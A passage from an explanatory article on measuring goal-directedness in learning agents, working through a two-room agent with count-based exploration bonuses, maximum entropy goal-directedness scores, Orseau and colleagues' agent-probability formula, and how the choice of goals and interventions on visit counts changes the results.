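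While the counts keep updating, the agent visits both rooms equally often. No utility over rooms predicts its choices better than a coin flip, so the agent's MEG is zero. But if the state includes the counts, a utility that penalises any difference between them predicts every choice except the ties. About half the choices are ties, so the MEG is 0.35 per choice. The lifetime total of the bonuses would predict the choices less well, because it doesn't depend on the order of the visits.

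Including the counts also makes overfitting easy. The counts identify the room the agent has just entered, so a flexible enough utility can reward the exact path in a single recorded run. To avoid this, the observer needs either a simple class of utilities or many runs from the same starting counts.

The dependence on what the observer considers is even clearer in Orseau and colleagues' formula. The table shows the formula's results for 20 choices, with running counts taken from a typical sequence.

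| Counts | Goals considered | What a device's rule may use | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, always left | Left, right | Last choice | 66% |
| Running | Left, right | Last choice | 20% |
| Running | Left, right, even split | Last choice | 94% |
| Running | Left, right, even split | Visit counts | 61% |

Adding the goal of an even split raises the probability from 20% to 94%. Letting the device's rule use the counts lowers it to 61%, because "enter the less visited room" works about equally well whether it is treated as a goal or as a reflex.

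This sensitivity supports part of the argument in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The paper argues that behavioural measures depend on how researchers formalise goals and agents, and that measures based on a system's internals depend on how researchers interpret them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines both kinds of measure, partly because an agent can fail at a goal for lack of ability. The same problem affects any learner judged before it has finished training.

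Observers can test competing explanations of a learner's behaviour by intervening. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour after an intervention, while a spurious one may not. For an agent trained on count-based rewards, the natural intervention is to edit the counts, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues did when they gave their maze agents a false count table. A fixed preference for certain squares would not have predicted how those agents responded.
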